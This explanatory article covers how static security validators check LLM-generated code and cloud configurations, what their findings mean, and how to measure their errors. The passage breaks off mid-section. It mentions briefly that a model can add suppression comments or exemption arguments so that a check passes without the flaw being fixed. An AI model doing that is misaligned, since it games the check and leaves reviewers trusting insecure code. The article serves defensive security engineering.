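# Automatic security validators for generated code and configurations: how they work and what a pass means

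## What does an automatic validator check, and when is an output truly dangerous?

An automatic security validator is a program that checks code or a configuration file against a fixed set of rules, without running it, and reports each violation. Security engineers have long used such programs on code written by people, mostly under the name static application security testing (SAST). Bandit checks Python, Semgrep covers many languages, and GitHub's CodeQL traces how data moves through a program. Similar tools check infrastructure as code, the text files that software uses to create servers, networks and permissions. Large language models now write a growing share of both code and configurations, and a validator is often the first check on their output.

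*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) uses "validator" more broadly, for any deterministic script that passes or fails an AI agent's work without a human approving the verdict. This includes scripts that test a service after it has gone live. Those tests are not static validators, because a static validator never runs the output. A static validator can, however, check output that is still unfinished.

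### From the model to the gate

Suppose a developer asks a model for a web page that shows customers their invoices, and the model writes a Python file. The validator checks the file's text against its rules and reports a finding for each place where a rule is broken. A typical finding from Bandit gives the rule's number, a short message, a severity, a confidence level, the file and line, and the type of flaw. A file passes if it has no findings and is flagged otherwise.

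A finding has no effect until it reaches the gate, the point in the pipeline where the verdict decides what happens to the file. The gate can block the file, so that nobody can merge or deploy it while the finding stands. It can let the file through with the finding attached as a warning for someone to read. Or it can return the finding to the model and ask for a revision. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) asked for revisions while the model was still writing. They ran Semgrep after each completed line, and when it flagged a line, they removed the code from that line onward and showed the model the warning before it continued.

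Whether code passes a validator depends partly on the settings. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) counted a file as flagged if Bandit or Semgrep reported anything. Lunghi and colleagues ignored Bandit's findings below medium severity or medium confidence. The same file can therefore fail in the first study and pass in the second, so saying that code "passed" means little without specifying the tool, its rules and its threshold.

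### Flagged, weak and dangerous

A weakness is a flaw of a known security type. These types are usually named using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that lists SQL injection, for instance, as CWE-89. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* reproduces the definition of a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities".

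An output is dangerous only if it contains a weakness, an attacker can exploit that weakness where the output is deployed, and real harm follows. If an analyst runs a script with an SQL injection flaw on her own laptop against a scratch database, the weakness is real but nobody is there to exploit it. The same code would be dangerous behind a public login form, so the file alone doesn't show whether an output is dangerous.

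Whether the validator flags a file is a separate matter again, and it can come apart from danger in both directions.

A validator can flag a harmless use of an old hash function. MD5 turns a file into a short fingerprint, and it is no longer fit for signatures because an attacker can construct two different files with the same fingerprint. A generated build script might use MD5 only to detect incomplete downloads, where no attacker has anything to gain. Semgrep's *insecure-hash-algorithm-md5* still flags the script, because it matches every call to Python's MD5 function that lacks the argument `usedforsecurity=False`. Bandit's *B324* rates this kind of finding as high in both severity and confidence. The equivalent rule for the Python checker Ruff, Astral's *hashlib-insecure-hash-function (S324)*, comes with the sensible advice to avoid weak hashes "in security contexts", but the matched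 line doesn't show the context. The exempting argument adds a little context, but only as a declaration by whoever wrote the line. A model that added it to code for hashing passwords would suppress this finding without fixing the weakness.

The invoice page is the opposite case. Suppose it checks that the visitor has logged in, reads an invoice number from the web address, and displays that invoice, but never checks that the invoice belongs to the visitor. Any customer who changes 1042 to 1043 in the address bar can then read another customer's invoice. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which determines what that person may access. The page lacks the authorization check, a type of flaw called missing authorization (CWE-862). Yet each line is ordinary, correct code that calls no risky function. MITRE notes that flaws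 that depend on business rules in this way "might not be easily detectable via automatic code analysis", because the operations involved produce no clear error at the code level. Neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported missing authorization in any of the 1,355 Python files that Pourleyli and colleagues scanned, but the study's later attack stage confirmed six cases of it.

The information needed to judge whether a file is secure can be in a different file. OpenEMR is an open-source medical records system, and before a fix in 2022, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record through one of its pages. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) removed the faulty part of that page and had six language models rewrite it three times each. When the models were given only the page, none of the 18 attempts was secure, because the permission that the project requires for amendments appears in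 a different file. The page does contain a permission check, but it covers another kind of data and only determines how the form looks. A validator rule that required "some permission check" in every such file would therefore have passed the page. Stricter checks would not have solved the problem either. When the prompt included general security advice, some attempts required administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians who were supposed to use the page.

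### Counting the outcomes

To judge a validator one needs an independent check that serves as the truth about each output. Such a check is called an oracle. Setting its verdict against the validator's gives four possible outcomes. The numbers here are invented, for 100 generated files:

| | Insecure by the oracle | Secure by the oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (caught) | 8 (false alarms) | 16 |
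| Passed | 12 (missed) | 72 (rightly passed) | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The checksum script belongs among the false alarms and the invoice page among the misses.

In this table, precision is the share of flagged outputs that are insecure (8 of 16, or 50 percent). Recall is the share of insecure outputs that the validator flags (8 of 20, or 40 percent). The false positive rate is the share of secure outputs that it flags (8 of 80, or 10 percent). The base rate is the share of all outputs that are insecure (20 of 100, or 20 percent).

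People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. In the example, eight of the 16 findings are false alarms, so precision is 50%. Those eight are flagged out of 80 secure files, so the false positive rate is 10%.

Precision also means little without the base rate. As Lunghi and colleagues point out, a flag is informative only if flagged programs are insecure more often than programs in general. In the table, 50 percent of flagged programs are insecure, compared with 20 percent of all programs. If the base rate were 50 percent, flagging files at random would achieve the same precision. If a better model produced only 5 insecure files in 100, a validator with the same rules, recall and false positive rate would catch 2 of them and flag 9 or 10 secure ones, so its precision would fall to about 17 percent.

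Studies differ in which outputs they count. A page that refuses every request leaks no invoices, so it would count as secure even though it is useless. Both Yu and colleagues and Lunghi and colleagues therefore compare the validator with the oracle only on programs that also work as intended.

### More output, fewer readers

The 12 missed files become a bigger problem when code is generated. If a team merges 1,000 such files in the time it used to merge 100, and every rate stays the same, 120 insecure files pass instead of 12. Reviewers who read each change before it is merged have some chance of noticing that the invoice page never checks whose invoice it is. But Lunghi and colleagues observe that generated code now enters build pipelines with less human review, and Pourleyli and colleagues add that teams working with coding agents often take a clean scan as evidence of secure behaviour.

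Bakal's framework replaces human readers with scripts by design. An agent may act on its own where scripts cover all the organisation's requirements for an action. Where they cover only some, a person checks the rest, and where they cover none, a person supervises everything. The governance team aims to write more scripts so that more work can run unattended. This is reasonable for requirements that a script can settle completely, such as whether a deployment falls inside the permitted hours. It is much less reasonable for invoice ownership, where a script may pass the page and count as coverage without settling who owns the invoice. Bakal tried the framework at Yahoo and reports a survey of 67 engineers, who said it saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. The survey does not show how often the scripts miss something dangerous.

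### What serves as the truth

An oracle sorts the files into the table's two columns, and its errors carry over into every figure computed from the table. Four kinds of oracle are common.

An exploit is a working attack on the running program. Yu and colleagues wrote one for each of their 145 tasks, defined in advance what visible effect would count as success, and confirmed that it succeeded against the historical vulnerable version and failed against the repaired one. A successful exploit leaves little doubt that the program is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that the program withstood that attack. For 40 of the tasks, the researchers wrote three variants of the exploit, for example with the malicious input encoded differently, and 7.3 percent of the outputs that had resisted the original were vulnerable to a variant. Testing more variants could only raise that share. An attack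 can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. In one benchmark that Lunghi and colleagues used, models responded to a warning by making the server reachable only from its own machine, which blocked legitimate requests as well as attacks.

Exploits can mislead in the other direction when the language model that writes them also judges whether they worked. Pourleyli and colleagues had one model propose 394 suspected weaknesses, then gave the same model different instructions and had it try to exploit them. It confirmed 120 and marked another 208 as "not triggered", which the researchers explicitly do not treat as safe. The model confirmed all 15 suspected cases of a weak random number generator. The researchers suspect that the test often showed only that the generator was not cryptographic, which both stages detect from the same surface signs. They also warn against equating "exploitable"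 with "consequential". Weak randomness is easy to demonstrate but does little damage in many deployments.

A security test is a prepared input with an expected safe response. SecEvalPlus, another benchmark in the study by Lunghi and colleagues, has such tests for each of its 140 programming tasks. The tests are easy to repeat and give the same result each time. But they cover only the misuse their writer anticipated, so a test suite that logs in as a single customer won't reveal that the invoice page shows other customers' bills. A test that expects too specific a response can also fail a program that refuses the attack in another safe way.

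Human reviewers can consider the purpose of the code and the rules of the business, so human review is the natural remedy for both of the earlier examples, but it is less consistent than its reputation suggests. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, to label the same 50 generated programs as secure or not. They agreed on 33, which gives a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement came from strictness, as the first engineer called 30 programs secure and the second called 17 secure. A validator that flagged most of these programs would therefore look much more precise when judged against the second engineer's labels than against the first's. Reviewers may also be asked to check for only one type of weakness. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for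 Secure Code Generation* (2026), they labelled each sample only for the type its task was designed to provoke, so the labels don't cover other flaws in the same code.

A language model used as a judge reads the code and gives an opinion, and it is cheap enough to run thousands of times. Lunghi and colleagues tested such a judge on 50 programs. It agreed with the two engineers on 74 and 72 percent of them, while the engineers agreed with each other on only 33 programs, or 66 percent. On those 33, the judge matched them about 85 percent of the time. This makes it a passable substitute for a human reviewer on this kind of task, though it is as uncertain as one and 50 programs is a small sample. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) adds that such verdicts vary widely with the wording of the prompt and the surrounding context, and that the judge does not directly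 observe what the program does when it runs.

Some studies use a second validator as the oracle. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) relies on 41 CodeQL rules, acknowledges that they produce both false positives and false negatives, and supplements them with a manual review of 40 outputs. This is practical for comparing models, but it is close to circular for judging a validator, because rule-based tools tend to miss the same problems and sometimes share rules. Semgrep's MD5 rule lists a line of Bandit's source code as its origin, and Ruff's version derives from a Bandit plug-in. If all three flag the checksum script, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

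## How is a validator for generated code built?

The Python function below belongs to a small web application. It takes a customer's name from the web address and looks up that customer's invoices.

```python
def find_invoices(request):
    name = request.GET["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

For a customer called Smith, the database receives a query that ends in `customer = 'Smith'`. But a visitor can also type `x' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. Because `'1'='1'` is always true, the database returns every customer's invoices. This is SQL injection (CWE-89). The standard repair passes the name separately from the command, so that the database library treats anything the visitor types as a name:

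```python
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = %s", [name])
```

A validator should flag the original function and pass the repaired one. Engineers can write such a rule in several ways, which differ in how much of the program the rule analyzes.

### Matching text

The simplest rule is a regular expression, a template for a sequence of characters:

```
SELECT.*" *\+
```

It matches any line that contains the word SELECT and, later in the line, a double quotation mark followed by a plus sign, so it flags the original function and passes the repaired one.

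It also flags a comment that warns colleagues not to write `"SELECT ..." + name`, because a regular expression doesn't distinguish code from comments. It misses the same flaw when the variable is inserted with curly brackets, as is common in Python, because a line like `f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '{name}'"` has no plus sign. A second expression would catch that version, but a query that is split over two lines or uses single quotation marks could still get past both. *CWEval* (2025) describes a similar problem in earlier evaluations of generated code, which reported one insecure program but missed two that differed only slightly from it.

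Text matching has one lasting advantage, which is that it works on anything, including half a function or code with a missing bracket.

### Matching structure

A parser turns the text of a program into a syntax tree. In the tree for `find_invoices`, the third line is an assignment. Its left side is the variable `query`, and its right side is an addition that joins a string, the variable `name` and another string. The tree leaves out comments and line breaks, so a rule that searches it avoids the false alarm above.

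Bandit works this way. It builds the tree for a Python file and runs a set of small checking functions over it. Bandit's *B608* is the check for SQL injection, and in outline it does the following:

```
for each string in the tree:
    if the string resembles SQL and the code joins it to something else:
        report B608 with medium severity
        confidence = medium if this happens inside execute(...), otherwise low
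```

"Joins" covers the plus sign, the curly brackets and two older ways of inserting values into a string, so a single rule replaces several regular expressions. In `find_invoices`, though, the finding has only low confidence, because Bandit looks for a call to `execute` or `executemany` directly around the joined string, and here the call comes a line later. OpenSSF's *CWE-89* includes an example in which a student's name deletes the table of students. Bandit reports that one with low confidence too, so a gate that ignores findings below medium confidence, as Lunghi and colleagues' did, would let it through.

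Semgrep also matches structure, but its rules look like the code they search for. A name that starts with a dollar sign stands for any piece of code, and three dots stand for anything in between:

```yaml
pattern: |
  $QUERY = "..." + $VALUE + "..."
  ...
  $CURSOR.execute($QUERY)
```

Because `$QUERY` must be the same variable in both places, this pattern connects the joined string to the later call, which B608 does not do. Published rules use the same technique. For example, Semgrep's *sqlalchemy-sql-injection*, for the database library SQLAlchemy, matches a function whose parameter ends up in a formatted string inside a query.

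Neither tool's rule takes into account where the inserted value comes from. Both flag this loop, although no visitor can influence the two table names:

```python
for table in ("invoices", "refunds"):
    query = "SELECT * FROM " + table + " WHERE paid = 0"
    cursor.execute(query)
```

And both miss this version of the original flaw, because no single expression joins the SQL text to the name:

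```python
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '"
query += name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

### Tracing data

What makes `find_invoices` insecure is that text from a stranger reaches the database as part of a command. Taint analysis checks for this directly. Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview* describes the parts of such a rule. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, and data from a source is "tainted". A sink is an operation that tainted data must not reach. A sanitizer is an operation that makes the data safe, and a propagator is one that passes the taint from one value to another. A rule for the invoice function could look like this:

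```yaml
mode: taint
pattern-sources:
  - pattern: request.GET[...]
pattern-sanitizers:
  - pattern: int(...)
pattern-sinks:
  - patterns:
      - pattern: $CURSOR.execute($SQL, ...)
      - focus-metavariable: $SQL
```

The variable `name` is tainted from the second line of the function. The addition in the next line passes the taint to `query`, which then reaches `execute`, so Semgrep reports a finding and the path the data took. Semgrep also flags the version with `+=`, because taint passes through assignments and operators by default. It doesn't flag the loop over table names, because the loop contains no source. If the page looked up invoices by number and converted the visitor's input with `int`, Semgrep wouldn't flag that either, since a number can't contain a quotation mark.

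The last line of the rule restricts the sink to the first argument of `execute`, which holds the command. Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques* explains that without this restriction, a sink covers every argument. The rule would then flag the repaired function, where the name is passed safely as the second argument, and a model that had already made the correct repair would receive the same warning again.

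CodeQL is a more thorough design of the same kind. Lunghi and colleagues describe how it stores a program in a relational database, over which its rules run as queries, and how it follows data from one function into another. Semgrep's free edition only follows data within a single function. In outline, CodeQL's rule for SQL injection in Python amounts to this:

```
find every source and sink such that
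    a remote user controls the data at the source, and
    a known library executes the text at the sink as SQL, and
    data flows from source to sink without passing a sanitizer
```

Taint analysis has its own false alarms. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues work through one in *ZeroFalse* (2025), taken from a Java test suite by the security organisation OWASP. The program puts three values into a list, of which only the middle one comes from the visitor. It then deletes the first value and uses the second of the two that remain. Translated into Python, the steps are:

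```python
values = ["safe", name, "moresafe"]
values.pop(0)
chosen = values[1]        # always "moresafe"
```

The query contains `chosen`, so the visitor's text never gets into it. CodeQL still reported SQL injection because tainted data went into the list, a value from the list went into the query, and the analysis did not determine which value was at which position.

In the previous example, the analyser raised a false alarm because it treated the whole container as tainted. Semgrep's documentation describes the opposite error, where the analyser treats a container as clean and misses a flaw. A program adds the visitor's input to a Python set, then takes out an arbitrary element and passes it to a sink. That element can be the visitor's input, so the code is insecure, but a plain taint rule misses it because it doesn't connect adding an element with the contents of the set. The rule's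 author has to supply a propagator, a feature of the paid edition, to make that connection.

Some flaws don't fit the idea of a path from source to sink at all. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the help page for CodeQL's query, lists a third way to write the lookup:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '%s'", [name])
```

This is the repaired function, except that the programmer has put quotation marks around the placeholder. GitHub marks such code as vulnerable because most database libraries add their own quotation marks, and the two pairs cancel out. The Semgrep rule above passes it because the name enters through the argument that the rule treats as safe.

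### Why both kinds of error cannot disappear

It is natural to hope that a sufficiently clever analyser would settle all such cases. A result from the theory of computation rules this out. Consider a page that first runs some other program, with fixed contents, and only then builds its query from the visitor's input:

```python
def page(request):
    run(program)
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '"
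                   + request.GET["name"] + "'")
```

If `program` eventually stops, the next line runs and a visitor can inject SQL. If it runs forever, the query never runs and there is nothing to exploit. A validator that was right about every such page could therefore determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial question about what a program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks, and that includes the security questions that matter here.

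A validator that always gives a verdict must therefore either flag some secure programs or pass some insecure ones. It can avoid either error entirely, but only by allowing the other. For example, a validator that flags every program misses no insecure ones. Most taint analysers lean towards false alarms. Iranmanesh and colleagues explain that they tend to treat every path through the code as possible, so as to miss as few real flaws as they can. Such an analyser would flag the page above without checking whether `program` stops.

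The theorem does not establish how often errors occur, however. The list with three values is a finite problem that a more precise analysis could solve, and programs with flaws hidden behind an endless computation are rare. In practice, most errors have more ordinary causes.

### Unmodelled libraries and fixed lists

The developers of an analyser write models of library functions because the analyser seldom examines the code of every library that a program uses. A model is a short description such as "this function executes its first argument as SQL". If a function has no model, the analyser has to rely on an assumption about what the function does.

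In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user reported that Bandit flagged a function that assembled an SQL query from its parameters, while CodeQL reported nothing. A CodeQL maintainer replied that a function which only builds and returns a string is safe by CodeQL's definition. CodeQL reports a finding only if a user controls part of the string and the string reaches a place where it runs as SQL. After the reporter supplied more code, it turned out that CodeQL also had no model of the data tables in pandas, a widely used Python library, which was at least one reason it reported nothing. The maintainer guessed that Bandit takes a rougher approach, with more results and probably more false positives. Both tools behaved as designed. Bandit's rule doesn't check whether the string reaches a place where it runs as SQL, so it needs no model of pandas.

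Functions without a model can also cause false alarms. Semgrep's free edition does not look inside the functions that code calls. By default, Semgrep assumes that such a call passes taint from its arguments to its result. If a team has written its own function `clean_name` that removes every dangerous character, Semgrep will flag its output until someone adds the function to the list of sanitizers. The `taint_assume_safe_functions` setting reverses this assumption. It stops the false alarms from `clean_name`, but it also makes Semgrep miss real problems when a visitor's text passes through a function that does not sanitize it, such as one that only trims spaces.

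The lists of sources and sinks have the same difficulty, since whether a value is trustworthy depends on the application. A file name read from a configuration file is a source if customers can upload that file, but harmless if only administrators can edit it. Lunghi and colleagues cite research which found that FlowDroid, a mature taint analyser for Android apps, produced both false alarms and misses because its fixed lists ignored what an app was for. Larger rule sets don't reliably fill the gaps either. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) presents a program that lets an attacker run operating system commands, written by a Qwen model using a technique meant to make its code more secure. CodeQL found nothing with either its default rules for this weakness or GitHub's extended ones.

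### The parts around the rule

A rule needs several additions before a gate can use it. One is a link to the CWE catalogue, usually a number that the rule's author attaches. *SecDrift* (2026), which scanned generated code with Bandit and Semgrep, links Bandit's rule B608 to SQL injection (CWE-89) and rules B602, B605 and B607 to operating system command injection (CWE-78). The number classifies the rule, not the code it flags, so a B608 finding on the loop over table names is labelled CWE-89 even though nobody can inject anything there.

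The rule's author usually also assigns its severity, an estimate of how much harm the flaw would do, and its confidence, an estimate of how likely the finding is to be right. GitHub gives its SQL injection query a severity of 8.8 and a precision of "high", which is a grade and not a measured share of correct findings. Grades also determine which rules run. According to GitHub's *CodeQL query help for Python*, the extended security suite adds queries with slightly lower precision and severity to the default ones. The two grades can differ sharply within a rule. Semgrep's *doctrine dbal dangerous query*, a rule for a PHP database library, has high impact, low likelihood and low confidence, so a gate that blocks on impact would stop code that a gate based on confidence would let through.

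Developers also need a way to overrule a finding they have checked. In Bandit, the comment `# nosec B608` at the end of a line switches off rule B608 for that line, and Semgrep has a similar comment, `nosemgrep`. This is sensible when a person has reviewed the code and takes responsibility for the exception, but a model can add the comment as easily as it can add the argument that exempts an MD5 call. Both tools have an option to ignore such comments, and there is good reason to use it in a gate for generated code.

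A validator needs a separate way to handle code that does not parse. Without a syntax tree, a structural rule has nothing to search, so the validator returns no findings, and a gate that checks only for findings will pass the file. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that CodeQL found syntax errors in 116 of 7,696 AI-generated files, or about 1.5 percent. The errors were unevenly spread, with 41 in the 69 TypeScript files from GitHub Copilot.

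Lunghi and colleagues had to handle code that does not parse in two places. They ran Semgrep during generation only at points where the unfinished code was valid Python. They also tested a method in which a model proposes several repairs and keeps the one with the fewest findings. For that method, they first discarded every proposal that did not parse, because a broken file would otherwise have been chosen as the cleanest. For a gate, the safe choice is to treat "could not analyse" as a separate result that blocks the file.

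Finally, someone has to test the rule. Semgrep's *Test rules* describes how an author can mark lines in a sample file where the rule should or should not produce a finding. For the invoice rule, such a file might contain:

```python
name = request.GET["name"]
# ruleid: invoice-sql-injection
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
# ok: invoice-sql-injection
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = %s", [name])
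# todoruleid: invoice-sql-injection
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '%s'", [name])
```

In a Semgrep rule's tests, `ruleid` means the rule must flag the next line, and `ok` means it must not. `todoruleid` marks a known miss to fix later, and `todook` marks a known false alarm. Lines with a "todo" mark never make the test fail, so Semgrep can report that all tests passed for a rule whose author has documented both misses and false alarms.

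An author who has just learned of a flaw thinks mainly about catching it and can easily neglect the samples marked `ok`. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) shows what can go wrong without them, using Semgrep results on vulnerable C and C++ code and on fixed versions of such code. Semgrep flagged 46.5 percent of the vulnerable cases and 47.9 percent of the fixed ones. One generic rule about `memset`, a function that fills a block of memory with a fixed value, produced 63 percent of all the findings. It fired in 3,837 vulnerable cases and 3,932 fixed ones. The rule would look productive if it were tested only on vulnerable samples, but the fixed samples show that its findings have almost nothing to do with whether the code is vulnerable.

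Rules from established tools need checking too. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* uses CodeQL rules, including 12 that researchers wrote for particular test scenarios. When the makers of the original benchmark inspected its queries by hand, they found one false positive and one false negative, which they reported to the CodeQL team.

### Validators made for model output

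Meta built the Insecure Code Detector specifically for code from language models and described it in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, December 2023). It has about 189 rules for 50 CWE types in eight programming languages, and Meta designed it to handle incomplete code and code that does not parse.

For this reason it combines several rule languages. Some rules are regular expressions, which need no syntax tree. Others use Semgrep, and for C and C++ there are also rules in weggli, a search tool for the structure of those two languages. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) prints one rule in all three forms. It concerns `strcpy`, a C function that copies text into a block of memory without checking whether the text fits. The regular expression is:

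```
strcpy\([^,]+,\s*[^)]+\)
```

It matches any call with two arguments, even when the text is certain to fit. This is deliberate. Bhatt and colleagues say the detector looks for insecure coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities. By this standard, even the finding on the MD5 checksum script would be correct.

The detector was first used to measure and compare models. Meta later used it as a gate under the name CodeShield, which it released with its Llama 3 models. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages that let CodeShield keep up with a model producing code for a waiting user. The first stage scans everything with lightweight rules and takes about 60 milliseconds. If it finds something suspicious, the second stage examines the code more thoroughly, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's own use, about 90 percent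 of inputs needed only the first stage.

This arrangement saves time, but it limits recall in a way the paper does not discuss. The second stage receives only the code that the first stage has flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch what the first stage misses. The recall of the whole system therefore can't be higher than that of the first stage's quick rules.

Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate CodeShield with almost the same flaw as the one in the invoice function. A coding agent copies a popular but insecure example from the web that joins a visitor's input to an SQL command. CodeShield rejects the change and accepts it only once the agent rewrites it with a parameterised query. The paper concludes that "unsafe code never lands", which is too strong a claim even by Meta's own figures.

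Those figures come from a 2023 test in which Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand as secure or insecure and compared the labels with the detector's results. Precision was 96 percent and recall 79 percent, so the detector missed about one in five insecure outputs. The researchers considered this good enough for estimating a model's overall tendency to write insecure code. A detector used as a gate has to meet a stricter standard, because each insecure output it misses goes into the product.

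There is also reason to expect lower figures on other code. The labelled outputs were responses to Meta's own test prompts, which Meta had created by running the detector over open-source code and asking models to write something similar to what it flagged. The outputs were therefore likely to contain the kinds of flaw the detector has rules for. A missing authorization check would seldom come up, so the 79 percent recall is weak evidence of how the detector handles flaws outside its rules.

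The precision would also change with the base rate. If 30 percent of the labelled outputs were insecure, the published figures would imply a false positive rate of about 1.4 percent. In a product where only 5 percent of outputs are insecure, the same detector would have a precision of about 75 percent.

Later papers from Meta add no new measurement, as far as their descriptions show. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) gives the same two percentages for the same procedure and warns that the tool "is not a panacea". *LlamaFirewall* cites the percentages from that paper. Independent researchers have used CodeShield, but no outside group appears to have repeated the accuracy test. For instance, *LLM-CSEC* (2025) ran CodeShield alongside CodeQL and the commercial scanner Snyk Code on C and C++ programs written by language models. *LLM-CSEC* counts 23 CodeShield rules for those two languages.

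## How is a validator for generated configurations built?

Suppose the invoice application runs on servers that Amazon Web Services (AWS) starts and stops as demand changes. AWS creates each new server from a template called a launch configuration. In Terraform, a common infrastructure-as-code tool, a model might write that template like this:

```hcl
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "invoice_servers" {
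  associate_public_ip_address = true
  instance_type               = "t3.small"
  image_id                    = "ami-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"
}
```

The file gives each server a public internet address, and chooses a machine size and a system image. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, uses a nearly identical file as an example because it breaks rule CKV_AWS_8 of the open-source scanner Checkov, which requires an encrypted disk. The repair adds a block inside the resource:

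```hcl
  root_block_device {
    encrypted = true
  }
```

The flaw in the original configuration is a missing setting, not an incorrect line, so taint analysis has no path to trace from a source to a sink.

Configurations also lack most of the other checks that programmers rely on. A developer can test a function by calling it, but Chauhan points out that configurations have no comparable test suites. The closest equivalent to running this one is to create real servers. Its meaning also depends on the cloud provider. Leaving out the encryption setting matters only because AWS treats a missing value as "false", according to the documentation for Prowler, a cloud security tool. The danger often comes from a combination of resources. A public address is normal for a web server, but it becomes a problem if the server's firewall, which the model may have defined in another file, accepts remote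 logins from anywhere.

### Parsing and schema checks

A configuration validator starts by parsing the file into a tree of keys and values. Baset, Suneja and colleagues describe how IBM's ConfigValidator does this for many formats in *Usable Declarative Configuration Specification and Validation for Applications, Systems, and Cloud*. One component collects the configuration files, another converts each into a tree or a table, and a rule engine then applies the rules. Someone writing a rule about encryption protocols can therefore name the setting and its acceptable values without dealing with each web server's file syntax.

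Parsing catches a missing bracket but not a setting that doesn't exist. A model might write `root_disk_encrypted = true`, which is valid Terraform syntax, but AWS has no such attribute. A schema check catches this error by comparing the file with the provider's list of resource types, attributes and permitted value types. In Terraform, the command `terraform validate` does this. Models invent attributes fairly often. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six models write templates for CloudFormation, AWS's own configuration language, and unexpected properties were the second most common error.

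The launch configuration passes both checks because the disk block is optional. A schema also leaves out much of what determines whether a configuration will work. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file that places a service in the Japan region, where the provider doesn't offer it.

As with code, a file that doesn't parse never reaches the security rules, so Hase and colleagues had to leave such files out of their Checkov results.

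### Rules about a single resource

Once the file has a valid structure, a scanner can apply security rules. In plain logic, CKV_AWS_8 does the following to a launch configuration:

```
for each launch configuration L:
    if L has no root_block_device, or
       L.root_block_device.encrypted is not true:
        report CKV_AWS_8 for L
```

The first condition catches the original file. Checkov's tests for the rule, which Snyk reproduces, cover the second condition. Setting `encrypted` to true passes, while setting it to false or leaving the disk block empty fails. If a setting is off by default, the rule has to treat leaving it out as a violation.

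Pattern matching can easily get this wrong. A published rule from Semgrep searches a launch configuration for an `ebs_block_device` block, which defines an additional disk, and reports the block unless it contains `encrypted = true`. Because the rule needs a block to match, on its own it reports nothing about the original file, which has no disk block.

Other scanners have their own versions of the check. KICS's *Block Device Is Not Encrypted* gives examples for both the main disk and additional ones, including disks that a file defines by passing settings to a reusable module. Aqua Security's *Enable Launch Config At Rest Encryption* lists the rule for the scanner Trivy as high severity, while Palo Alto Networks' *AWS EC2 Auto Scaling Launch Configuration is not using encrypted EBS volumes* lists the same flaw as low. A gate that blocks only medium and high findings would therefore stop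 the file under Trivy's rating but accept it under Palo Alto Networks' rating. Scanners also disagree about much more than severity.

A rule that checks a single resource works well when one attribute is enough to decide the result. CKV_AWS_8, for example, checks whether a launch configuration's disk is encrypted. When Chauhan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repair a configuration that failed this rule, the model switched off the public address but left the disk unencrypted. A hurried reviewer might have accepted the change because it looks like a security improvement, but the configuration still failed.

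The rule works less well when the file doesn't show whether a disk will be encrypted. An additional disk can be a copy of a snapshot, an earlier disk image stored in AWS. Prowler's documentation advises against setting `encrypted` in that case, because the snapshot determines whether the disk is encrypted. A rule that requires `encrypted = true` would flag a file that follows this advice, even if the snapshot is encrypted.

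### Rules about linked resources

Now suppose the model adds a firewall, which AWS calls a security group, and attaches it to the servers with the line `security_groups = [aws_security_group.web.id]`:

```hcl
resource "aws_security_group" "web" {
  ingress {
    from_port   = 22
    to_port     = 22
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}
```

Port 22 is for remote logins, and `0.0.0.0/0` means every address on the internet. A rule about security groups alone would flag this block even if it protected only servers without a public address. To report the dangerous combination, the validator turns the files into a graph, with a node for each resource and an edge for each reference, and searches for a connected pair:

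```
for each launch configuration L and security group S:
    if L refers to S, and
       L gives its servers a public address, and
       S admits port 22 from every address:
        report L and S
```

Checkov has a separate family of graph rules, whose names begin with CKV2. At least one of them was harder for models to satisfy in Chauhan's benchmark, where none of the three models repaired a violation of CKV2_AWS_33, even with feedback from the scanner.

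ConfigValidator also has rules that span several components, but its engine evaluates each condition separately and combines the verdicts with "and" or "or". One such rule checks the encryption settings of a web server, a network setting of the operating system and the certificate path of a database. Separate checks are enough when every component has to meet a fixed standard, but they wouldn't be enough for the login example, where the validator must determine which security group belongs to which servers.

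A graph built from files has gaps wherever a file refers to something that already exists in the cloud. If the launch configuration names another team's security group only by its AWS identifier, the graph doesn't show which ports that group opens.

### The computed plan

So far the validator has worked on the text as written. But Terraform files often contain variables:

```hcl
  root_block_device {
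    encrypted = var.encrypt_disks
  }
```

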